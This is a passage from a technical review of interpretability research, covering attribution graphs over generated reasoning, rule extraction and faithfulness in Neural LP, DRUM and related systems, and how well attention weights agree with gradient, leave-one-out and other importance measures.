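*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested for a similar problem by shuffling the sentences of the reasoning and measuring the attention again. On average, 29% of the attention at the final answer went to the reasoning, but the comparison suggested that this was largely due to the reasoning's position. In one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, attention to real and shuffled reasoning differed by 7 to 15 percentage points, even though the paper calls its reasoning sometimes "decorative". A model's attention can thus depend on the content of its reasoning even when the reasoning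 makes little difference to the answer.

*ATTNPO* (2026) looks for heads that attend to essential steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its answer. It uses three other language models to label steps as essential or redundant, and keeps only the steps on which all three agree. A match between a head's attention and such labels is evidence only of plausibility.

Attention may not be the best internal signal for identifying which reasoning steps matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's activations, the vectors it computes while running. The activations held more information than the words about which steps matter, even before the model had written the next steps. A score based on attention from later sentences can't be computed at that point.

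### Influence that passes through generated text

Written reasoning also makes it harder to trace an answer back to the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that Ann buys three boxes of four pens and then gives two pens away, and asks how many she has left. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". It can take the 12 in the second line from the first, so the prompt's words about the boxes may have little direct influence on the second line, although the answer depends on them.

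Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual methods miss this. These methods score the answer against the prompt and discard its dependence on text that the model has already generated. Walker and Ewetz keep those scores and build a graph from them. They can start from any method that scores how much earlier text influences later text. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. With invented figures, the pen example might look like this:

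| Generated sentence | Influence of "three boxes" | Influence of "gives two away" | Influence of "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| 12 − 2 = 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The boxes have a third as much direct influence on the answer (0.1) as the gift (0.3). The graph also includes the influence that passes through the first line, which adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the boxes and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the gift. The totals are 0.64 for the boxes and 0.36 for the gift.

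In longer solutions, one sentence can influence another along paths through many intermediate sentences. If A is the matrix of direct influences, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers paths with one sentence in between, A³ covers paths with two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can only depend on earlier text. It equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so a computer can add up the influence along all the paths at once.

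Walker and Ewetz evaluated the graph with an erasure test. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked how quickly the probability of the original output fell. A smaller area under the probability curve means a better ranking. Across four models, three datasets, five base methods and two ways of scoring the curve, the graph beat direct influence in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 11 to 16%, depending on the group of tests.

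The "up to 40%" in their abstract comes from a different test, on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. That test measures how many of the relevant sentences get roughly equal credit, which assumes that the model needs them all about equally.

None of the five base methods uses attention weights alone. One multiplies them by integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank input and the real one. The table compares this method with one that replaces each sentence and measures the drop in the output's probability. The figures are areas under the curve on MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

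| Base method | Model | Direct influence | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × integrated gradients | Llama 3 8B | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | Qwen 3 8B | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Sentence replacement | Llama 3 8B | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| Sentence replacement | Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.230 |

Attention-based scores with the graph do worse than sentence replacement without it. Part of this gap may come from the test, which replaces sentences with the same markers as the replacement method. Still, the choice of base method matters at least as much here as the graph does.

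The erasure tests remove only prompt sentences, so they don't directly check the links between generated sentences. The graph also simplifies how sentences affect the answer. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against the answer, and adding up paths treats influence as linear, although transformers are nonlinear. Walker and Ewetz therefore describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a reading of the model's internal computation. Any mistakes in the base scores also carry over into the graph. If the model had worked out 12 directly from the prompt, the 0.6 in the pen example would be wrong, and so would the 0.64.

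## Reading logical rules off attention weights

Walker and Ewetz had to estimate how much one sentence influences another, because a language model has no explicit links between sentences. Some smaller systems do have explicit links. They answer questions from a knowledge base, a store of facts such as "New York is a city in the USA", and attend to the relations in those facts instead of to words. A researcher can follow the large weights from step to step and print the result as an if-then rule, such as "if a company has an office in a city and the city is in a country, then the company has an office in that country".

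Such a rule is a stronger claim than a set of highlighted words because it includes the intermediate step and is meant to hold for every company.

### Attention over relations

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, the best-known of these systems. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who built the review classifier.) Neural LP represents each relation as a matrix with one row and one column per entity. An entry is 1 if the knowledge base contains that relation between the two entities, and 0 otherwise. Each entity is a vector with a 1 at its own position and zeros elsewhere.

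Multiplying a company's vector by the matrix for "has an office in city" gives a vector with a 1 at each city where the company has an office. Multiplying that result by the matrix for "city in country" gives a vector that counts those cities by country. If the company has offices in New York and Chicago, the entry for the USA is 2.

The system has to learn which matrices to multiply. One of the test datasets has 237 relations, or 474 with their inverses, so there are about 225,000 possible two-step chains for each kind of question. Neural LP does not learn a separate confidence for each chain. It gives every relation an attention weight at each step and multiplies by the weighted sum of all the matrices, which takes only 2 × 474 = 948 relation weights:

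uₜ = Σₖ aₜₖ Mₖ (Σₛ bₜₛ uₛ)

Here u₀ is the vector of the entity in the question, Mₖ is the matrix of relation k, and aₜₖ is the weight on that relation at step t. A second set of attention weights, bₜₛ, covers the results of earlier steps. Each step can start from any earlier result, so the system can skip steps and learn short rules as well as long ones. After the last step, the system uses a final set of these weights to average all the results, and ranks the possible answers by their entries in that average.

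A small recurrent network computes both sets of weights with softmax. Its only input is the relation in the question, such as "has an office in country", so the weights are the same whichever company the question is about. Training adjusts the network to raise the score of the correct answer.

Reading attention weights is much better justified here than in a text classifier. The matrices contain only stored facts, without information that an encoder has mixed in from neighbouring words. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no output layer can turn a large weight into evidence against an answer.

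### From weights to rules

To recover rules, Yang and colleagues start with an empty rule whose confidence is 1. At each step, their procedure extends every partial rule with every relation and multiplies its confidence by the weights involved. In an invented example, step 1 gives a weight of 0.9 to "has an office in city". Step 2 gives 0.9 to the result of step 1 and 0.8 to "city in country", and the final average gives 0.9 to the result of step 2. The two-step rule then has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58.

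Each published confidence is divided by the largest one for the same relation, so the top rule always gets 1.00, however small its original confidence was. One top rule is that if a person is a national of a country, and the country contains a place, then the person married in that place. Taken literally, this means everyone married in every town in their country, but the rule can still help rank the possible answers because it favours places in the right country.

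The printed rule is also only part of what Neural LP uses to answer a question. The system keeps all its weights and adds up the contributions of all the chains. Yang and colleagues chose this design because they interpret the weights as confidences in different rules, not as an approximate choice of one rule.

Because the rules don't name particular entities, they can apply to new ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing every training fact about the entities in the test questions. On the hardest of three datasets, Neural LP ranked the correct answer in its top ten for 28% of questions. TransE, which learns a separate vector for each entity, did so for 0.5%.

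They also tried questions in ordinary English, using WikiMovies, a knowledge base of about 43,000 film-related entities and nine relations. To answer "Who is the writer of the film Blade Runner?", the system finds the entity by matching words in the question against the knowledge base. It keeps at most six of the question's words, all from the 100 most frequent, and averages their learned vectors. The network takes this average as input in place of the relation.

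Neural LP answered 94.6% of the 10,000 test questions correctly, compared with 93.9% for the best earlier system, a memory network. Most of the learned rules contain a single relation, such as "written by", so the experiment mainly tests whether the system can match a question to one of nine relations and provides only weak evidence about chains of relations. The attention weights also don't show which words in the question mattered, because the system averages the words with equal weight.

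### Why wrong chains get high confidence

Using one set of relation weights per step saves parameters but restricts which combinations of rules the system can represent. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) identified this flaw and built DRUM to correct it.

Take an invented relation that links people to their grandparents and to their siblings' siblings. Only two chains are right, "parent then parent" and "sibling then sibling". To use both, Neural LP has to put weight on both relations at both steps. With weights of 0.5 throughout, and ignoring the weights on earlier results, all four chains get the same confidence:

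| Step 1 | Step 2 | Leads to | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parent | parent | grandparents | 0.25 | yes |
| sibling | sibling | siblings' siblings | 0.25 | yes |
| parent | sibling | aunts and uncles | 0.25 | no |
| sibling | parent | siblings' parents | 0.25 | no |

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. With 0.9 on "parent" and 0.1 on "sibling" at both steps, the correct chains get 0.81 and 0.01, while the wrong ones get 0.09 each, so both outrank "sibling then sibling". The confidences of the two correct chains always have the same product as those of the two wrong chains, because both products contain the same four weights, so at least one wrong chain must score at least as high as the weaker correct chain.

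Sadeghian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system of this kind learns two three-step rules that differ at every step, it also learns at least two other rules, each with a confidence at least as high as that of the weaker original rule. The result covers Neural LP's rules of maximum length. A rule can therefore get a high confidence just because it shares a relation with a good rule.

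DRUM corrects a limitation of Neural LP that is visible when the confidences are arranged in a grid, with the first relation as the row and the second as the column. Neural LP can only produce rank-one grids, in which each entry is a row weight times a column weight. The family example needs positive numbers in two diagonal cells and zeros in the other two, and no rank-one grid has that pattern.

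DRUM adds several rank-one grids, each with its own attention weights. One grid can put all its weight on "parent" at both steps, and another can do the same with "sibling". In the sum, both correct chains have a confidence of 1 and both wrong chains have 0. The sum is a low-rank grid, or a low-rank tensor when the chains have more than two steps.

Sadeghian and colleagues prove that one grid per rule is enough to represent any set of rules exactly, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Their experiments used at most four grids, so a relation with many correct chains could pick up wrong ones.

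Two computer science students judged the quality of the rules. They read lists of extracted rules about family relations, sorted by confidence, and identified the first rule in each list that looked wrong. They didn't know which system had produced each list. The table gives the number of correct rules before that first wrong one, for rules of up to two steps.

| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
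| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

The results fit the theory, but they cover only three relations, and the paper doesn't report how often the students agreed. Counting also stops at the first error, so a list with one bad rule in third place gets the same score as a list that is all wrong from there on. Some errors are glaring, such as a rule among Neural LP's top three for "son" that implies a person's brother is their son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this rule's high confidence to the relation "brother", which also appears in the highest-ranked rule.

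### True rules and faithful rules

The students judged whether the rules were true of families, not whether they reproduced the model's predictions. In the family example, "parent then sibling" is false as a rule about the invented relation, but it describes Neural LP correctly, because the system adds 0.25 to the score of an aunt or uncle for each route that leads there. Deleting the rule from the printed list would please the students but make the list less faithful to the model. Like the physician's ratings of CAML's snippets, the students' judgements don't measure that faithfulness.

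Researchers can estimate whether a rule is true without looking at any model. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measures. A rule's support is the number of its predictions that the knowledge base already contains. Its standard confidence is the support divided by the total number of its predictions. But knowledge bases record what is true and leave out a great deal, so a missing fact may be either false or unrecorded.

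Suppose we use the rule that people speak the official language of the country where they were born to predict a language for each of three people. The knowledge base lists the predicted language for two of them and no language for the third. Standard confidence counts the third person as a counterexample, which gives 2/3. PCA confidence leaves out people with no recorded language, which gives 2/2. Both measures depend only on the rule and the stored facts, whereas Neural LP and DRUM compute a rule's confidence from the model's attention weights.

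Even a rule that looks right may have many exceptions. Under DRUM's top rule for "brother", A is C's brother if A is a nephew of one of C's uncles, but A and C could just as well be cousins.

### When extracted rules reproduce the model

In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik formally analysed whether rules extracted from Neural LP are faithful to the model. They call a set of rules sound if it derives only facts that the model predicts, and complete if it derives all of them. The rules are faithful if they are both sound and complete for every possible set of input facts. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard of this kind.

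In their analysis, the model predicts a fact if its score is above a prediction threshold, and the procedure prints a rule if its confidence is above an extraction threshold. They prove that the rules are sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold, because a single match of any printed rule then raises the score above the prediction threshold and no other term can bring it back down. With a lower extraction threshold, the printed rules can derive facts that the model does not predict.

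Completeness is harder. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that some Neural LP models don't correspond to any set of rules in Datalog, the standard language for if-then rules of this kind. For instance, in the office example, suppose the two-step rule has a confidence of 0.5, every other rule has a confidence of 0, and the prediction threshold is 0.75. A company with an office in one American city gets a score of 0.5 for the USA, which is below the threshold. A company with offices in two American cities gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the model predicts that it has an office in the USA.

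A Datalog rule can check whether a matching city exists, but it can't count the cities. If the procedure prints the office rule, the rule will also apply to the company with one city, which the model rejects. If the procedure doesn't print the rule, nothing explains the prediction for the company with two cities.

The proof shows that no other set of Datalog rules would match the model's predictions either. Suppose some rules derive the fact for the company with offices in New York and Chicago. If we treat Chicago as another name for New York, the rules still derive the fact, as long as they don't mention Chicago by name. But the company then has offices in only one city, and the model doesn't predict the fact for such a company.

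To test how much this matters in practice, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 benchmark datasets and extracted rules with the two thresholds set equal. The datasets were based on three knowledge bases. On those based on WordNet, the rules typically derived 5 to 30% of the facts that the model predicted, but on the others they often derived less than 3%.

This is partly because the confidence of a three-step rule is the product of seven attention weights, and seven weights of 0.5 multiply to about 0.008. Each rule can therefore fall below a threshold of 0.01 even when many matches of many rules together exceed it. The printed rules are sound, so they correctly describe a small part of the model's predictions.

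Tena Cucala and colleagues also fixed the problem by changing the model. Their version, max-Neural-LP, takes the maximum wherever Neural LP takes a sum, so its score for a fact comes from the best single match of one rule. The original extraction procedure is then faithful whenever the two thresholds are equal, so the strict standard can be met, at least by a model built to meet it. On the benchmarks, max-Neural-LP performed about as well as ordinary Neural LP.

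### The price of faithful rules

DRUM also counts matches, so it has the same problem. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, prove that some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog rules. In their experiments, the rules extracted in the usual way derived less than 7% of the models' predictions.

In their medical example, Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A model predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "a patient has any disease that one of their symptoms indicates" would explain this prediction, but it would also predict tuberculosis, which the model doesn't. A faithful rule has to combine two chains, one through the symptom and one through the contact. Neither Neural LP nor DRUM can produce such a rule, because each rule they output contains only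 one chain.

Wang and colleagues show that faithful extraction is possible for any DRUM model if the rules can combine chains and require different matches, such as contact with two different people who have flu. But their algorithm must consider a vast number of combinations, and they doubt it is practical. One alternative is to extract rules for a single dataset. These rules are sound for the model in general and account for all its predictions on that dataset, though perhaps not on others. Extracting them took less than three minutes on the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used.

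Another option is to restrict the model. SMDRUM replaces most of DRUM's sums with maximums but still adds up the results of the separate grids. MMDRUM replaces that last sum with a maximum too, which makes extracting faithful rules quick, but its rules can no longer combine two conditions. For example, it can't learn that a person who was born in a country and lives there is probably a citizen. The table shows F1 scores for predicting missing facts on four of the 13 datasets.

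| Dataset | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| FB15k-237, version 4 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 31.9 | 81.4 | 85.4 |

The effect of requiring faithful rules on a model's performance therefore depends heavily on the data. The most restricted model is the best of the three on family relations, but it scores less than half as high as DRUM on the NELL dataset. SMDRUM comes much closer to DRUM on NELL, but extracting its full set of rules can take exponential time.

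Even faithful rules may be hard to interpret if they have many conditions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some of SMDRUM's top rules about families add a second chain to a simple rule that already makes sense. The researchers suspect that many of these additions are irrelevant and come from overfitting.

### Rules that branch

*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) describes a system whose rules can branch and form loops. Each rule has a slot for every pair of variables, and the system learns weights over the possible relations for each slot. One option is a relation that always holds, which effectively leaves the slot empty. The rule about Alice's flu would have four variables (the patient, the symptom, the contact and the disease) and therefore six slots. It would need four of them and leave two empty.

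Johnson and colleagues are more careful about extraction than the Neural LP paper was. They distinguish a soft setting, where each slot holds a weighted mixture of relations, from a hard setting, where it holds exactly one. They say the soft model's results blend several logical paths and need not match those of any particular rule. Extracting a hard rule generally lowers accuracy somewhat, and the drop is smaller when training has pushed the weights close to a single choice per slot.

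They report that the extracted rules keep much of their predictive performance. This matters if you want to run the rules in place of the model, but it doesn't show that the rules explain the model, because two systems can be equally accurate and still predict different facts. Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the rules' predictions with the model's, as Tena Cucala and colleagues did for Neural LP.

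GLIDR's richer rules also make it slow at open questions such as "Which countries does this company have an office in?" It has to test each possible answer separately, whereas Neural LP scores every entity in one pass. On a benchmark with about 14,500 entities, GLIDR took around 40 hours on four high-end graphics processors to generate one set of predictions.

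## Whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance

Researchers can test a set of extracted rules by comparing its predictions with the model's, fact by fact, but the highlighted words in a film review make no predictions, so testing them requires another standard. Jain and Wallace used gradient importance and leave-one-out importance, which both measure how the output responds when the input changes. They reasoned that if attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction, the weights should rank the words in roughly the same order as these measures do.

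### Comparing two rankings

To compare the rankings, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau (τ). It looks at every pair of words and counts the pair as concordant if both rankings put the same word higher, and as discordant if they don't. When there are no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here is a short example with invented figures:

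| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| but | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| moving | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Five words make ten pairs. The two columns rank eight pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders ("slow" and "moving", and "but" and "film"), so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Both reversals lower τ equally, although only the one between "slow" and "moving" would affect what a reader concludes from the highlight.

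The proportion of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68 pairs in 100, compared with about 50 for unrelated rankings.

### Recurrent and averaging encoders

Jain and Wallace ran the comparison on seven classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one textual entailment task. Their main encoder was the bidirectional recurrent network, in which each word's hidden state also depends on the surrounding words. They compared it with an averaging encoder, which passes each word's vector through a small layer separately, so the hidden state at "dull" depends only on that word.

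The table shows the average τ between attention weights and the other measures for ten of the twelve tasks. Where it gives a range, the averages differ between labels.

| Task | Recurrent, gradients | Averaging, gradients | Recurrent, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
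| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting sentences | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
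| Entailment (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Attention weights and gradients agree only modestly on every task with the recurrent encoder, but they agree much better with the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder weakens the agreement by mixing information from different words. The model computes a weight for a hidden state that may contain information from the whole text, but the highlight assigns that weight to a single word.

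The classification tasks allow the fairest comparison because the two encoders classify about equally well. On question answering, the averaging networks do much worse, so the 0.84 on bAbI was measured on the attention weights of a poor model.

Statistical significance is not a useful guide here. The correlation with gradients is significant in practically every IMDB review but in fewer than 60% of the SST sentences, although τ is almost the same in both datasets. IMDB reviews are about nine times as long, and a weak correlation is easier to detect with more words.

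Jain and Wallace describe diabetes as a partial exception. A few words in a discharge summary are strong evidence of the disease, and they report that attention agrees better with the other measures in such cases, but their averages don't support this. The correlation with gradients is 0.38 for summaries that the model classifies as diabetic and 0.47 for the rest, and the correlation with leave-one-out importance is also lower for the diabetic summaries. Shuffling the attention weights gives clearer evidence of an exception, because it changes the prediction a lot for diabetic patients and usually very little on other tasks.

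Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute much of Jain and Wallace's paper but call the correlation experiment convincing. They also found that 20 Newsgroups hardly requires attention, since a network that gives every word equal weight gets an F1 score of 0.93 and one with learned weights gets 0.94. They argue that such a dataset can't test whether attention explains anything. This might account for the very low correlation on 20 Newsgroups, although equal weights also do as well as learned ones on AG News, where the correlation is around 0.4. And a reader who sees a highlight from the 20 Newsgroups model can't tell that the learned weights make so little difference.

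### Noise from unimportant words

Most words in a review have little to do with its label, and their order in any ranking may be close to random. An IMDB review of average length has 179 words, which form 15,931 pairs. If ten of the words matter, only 1,735 pairs, or 11%, include at least one of them. If attention and leave-one-out importance agree on all of those pairs but rank the other 169 words independently, τ would be only about 0.11, even though both highlights would show the same ten dark words.

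Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give an extreme example with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two imaginary methods both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. One method gives the remaining six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06, and the other method gives them the same scores in reverse. The two methods rank the six pairs of words that include "great" in the same order and the other 15 pairs in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ is (6 − 15) / 21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99.

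Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson's correlation. It has the opposite weakness, because one very large score can dominate it, as "great" does here. They also treat its higher values on real models as a sign that it estimates agreement better, but higher values alone don't show that.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge the noise but give two reasons to doubt that it is the whole problem. First, gradients and leave-one-out importance generally correlate with each other better than attention correlates with either, by more than 0.2 on average (entailment is an exception), although noise should lower that correlation too. Second, attention weights correlate better with leave-one-out importance in the averaging encoder than in the recurrent encoder, by about 0.375 on average, although noise should affect both encoders.

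These replies make it unlikely that noise alone explains the weak correlations. They don't show whether attention disagrees with the other measures about the few dark words that a reader notices or about the many pale ones. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement could still be strong for the top words.

Neely and Schouten (2020), two students at the University of Amsterdam, tested that possibility in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, a function that sets many weights to exactly zero. They then used a version of τ that compares only the top k words, where k is the number of words with non-zero weights. The table shows the range of averages over both labels and both importance measures.

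| Attention | Dataset | τ for the top words |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax, additive scores | SST | 0.78–0.82 |
| Sparsemax, additive scores | IMDB | 0.72–0.91 |
| Sparsemax, dot-product scores | SST | 0.01–0.26 |
| Sparsemax, dot-product scores | IMDB | 0.44–0.65 |
| Softmax, additive scores | SST and IMDB | 0.26–0.42 |

Attention can thus agree closely with the other measures about the top words, but how closely depends heavily on the scoring formula. The bottom row is most relevant to ordinary highlights, which use softmax. Agreement in that row remains modest even after the comparison drops the pale words, so noise from those words can't be the main reason it isn't higher.

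### Gradients with the attention weights held fixed

Changing a word's vector affects the output by changing both what the word contributes to the weighted sum and the attention weights. Jain and Wallace treated the attention weights as constant when they computed gradients, so their gradient importance leaves out any influence a word has through the weights.

Lopardo and colleagues worked out the full gradient for a one-layer classifier whose encoder doesn't mix words. With a single attention head, it has this form:

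gradient at word t = αₜa + (αₜ / √m)(cₜ − c̄)b

Here cₜ is the dot product of the output layer's weights θ and the hidden state for word t (the "θ · hidden state" column in the worked example at the start), and c̄ is the weighted average of these numbers over the text. The vectors a and b are the same for every word. The first term accounts for the change in the word's contribution, and the second accounts for the change in the weights.

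In the worked example, "dull" has 7.4 times the attention weight of "film". But the value for "dull", −2, is close to the average of −1.56, so shifting weight to or from it changes the total little. The value for "film", 0.5, is much further from the average. Multiplying each word's weight by its value's distance from the average gives 0.36 for "dull" and 0.23 for "film". A small change in the score of "dull" therefore affects the total only about 1.6 times as much as the same change in the score of "film".

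If we hold the attention weights fixed, only αₜa remains. Its length is proportional to the attention weight, so the two rankings would match in this simple model. The match isn't guaranteed in Jain and Wallace's version, because they multiply the gradient by the word's own vector and their averaging encoder includes a nonlinear step. But the attention weight is still a factor in every word's score, which helps explain why the two rankings agree so well for the averaging encoder in their table.

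"Attention is not Explanation" computes gradients with the attention weights held fixed, and defends this choice as suited to a heat map. The gradient then measures how much the output would change if a word changed slightly but kept the weight shown in the heat map. The paper also gives a better defence, which is that leave-one-out tests produce similar results. In those tests the model recomputes all its weights after a word is removed, and the correlations with attention for the recurrent encoder are still weak, at about 0.3 on IMDB.

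### Newer methods and transformers

Gradient and leave-one-out importance are simple measures, and neither is a ground truth. For example, if a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", removing either word may barely change the prediction because the other remains. Both words would then get low leave-one-out scores, even if the model relied on the pair. Jain and Wallace say they don't consider these measures ideal, and that it is subjective how strongly attention should correlate with them. They still think that consistently weak agreement between attention and several measures should give practitioners pause.

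This argument works best if the other measures agree with each other. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked whether five newer methods do. One is integrated gradients, which Walker and Ewetz also used. The other four are:

- LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for the text with those for a neutral input.
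- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. Both approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors.

They applied these methods to Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per word. They used 500 test examples from each of two sentiment datasets and three sentence-pair datasets. The table gives the average τ, excluding pairs of methods where one builds on the other.

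| Comparison | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Newer methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Newer methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the recurrent network, the newer methods agree with one another more than they agree with attention, but on DistilBERT they agree with attention slightly more. For sentiment predictions on single sentences, even the two SHAP methods, which approximate the same quantity, have a τ of only 0.04 with each other on DistilBERT, compared with 0.81 on the recurrent network.

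The choice of statistic doesn't explain the low agreement. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an expanded version of the study, reports similar results with Pearson's correlation. When Jukić and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with integrated gradients on DistilBERT, Pearson's correlation was higher than Kendall's τ but still only 0.20 to 0.27.

Highlights can look similar even when τ is low. For one sentence from a film review, the average τ is 0.01, but nearly all the methods highlight "technically" and the heat maps look alike at first glance.

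### What low agreement does to the test

Jukić and colleagues think that a trained model can have only one true ranking of the words behind a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that there is a single ideal ranking. A list of scores captures only a small part of what a model does, and several lists may capture it equally well.

The second view seems more convincing, because the methods measure different things. Lopardo and colleagues also derived a formula for LIME on their one-layer model. For a long text and a single head, a word's LIME score is roughly 1.5 times the difference between the word's weighted contribution and that of the placeholder that replaces it. So LIME measures the effect of replacing the word, while the gradient measures the effect of changing it slightly. The two methods can rank words differently even when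 both describe the model correctly.

Some of the disagreement may still have a removable cause. Jukić and colleagues trained models with a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to its own word's vector, which limits mixing between words. On SST, average agreement (τ) among the newer methods rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for the recurrent network and from 0.15 to 0.33 for DistilBERT. Mixing, which Jain and Wallace blame for attention's weak agreement with other measures, may therefore also make the other methods disagree with each other.

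Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. This seems right for transformers. On DistilBERT's predictions for IMDB reviews, LIME and integrated gradients correlate only weakly with each other (τ = 0.11), so a low correlation between attention and either method does not count against attention in particular.

For the recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied, however, LIME and integrated gradients have a τ of 0.65 on the same reviews, although LIME doesn't use gradients. Attention has a τ of about 0.2 with each. When two such different methods largely agree with each other but not with attention, it is reasonable to doubt the attention highlight, even without knowing the true ranking.

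The results for transformers also make it harder to follow Bastings and Filippova's advice to use saliency methods, such as gradient importance, instead of attention as an explanation. The alternative methods rank the words in a text very differently, so anyone who follows this advice has to choose among them.

In their 2021 paper, Neely and colleagues recommended separate diagnostic tests of each method. In 2022, they suggested trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. The human check measures only plausibility, as did the physician's ratings of CAML's snippets.

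## Whether a different highlight can give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also ran a test that doesn't depend on any other measure of importance. They changed only the attention weights in a trained classifier, keeping its hidden states and output layer fixed, and measured how much the prediction changed. They reasoned that if a highlight explains a model's prediction, a very different highlight should lead to a different prediction.

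Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the highlight suggests that "waste" was largely responsible. They then found another set of attention weights that highlights entirely different words, chiefly "was", but leaves the probability at 0.01.

### Two ways of changing the weights

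The test needs one measure of distance between predictions and another between sets of attention weights. For predictions, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two labels, TVD is the size of the change in either label's probability, so a change from 0.17 to 0.20 is a TVD of 0.03.

For attention weights, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares two sets of weights, α and β, with their average, m = (α + β)/2:

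JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ/mₜ)

The result is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has a positive weight in both sets, however long the text is.

In the simpler experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled the learned weights among the words 100 times and took the median TVD. For the "waste" review, the median was 0.006. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight and shuffling still barely changed the prediction.

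The other experiment searches for adversarial attention distributions. For each text, it optimises several sets of weights to be as far as possible from the learned ones and from each other, with a heavy penalty if the TVD exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers can add up to a large TVD. Each text's score is the largest JSD found within the tolerance.

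Many scores were close to 0.69, which means that the two highlights had almost no overlap. Scores were only slightly lower for texts where a single word had a large weight.

### Why the alternatives exist

The output layer sees only a weighted sum, and different weights can produce the same sum. Suppose that multiplying three words' hidden states by θ gives 2, 1 and 3:

| Weights | Calculation | Sum |
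|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 | 2 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 | 2 |

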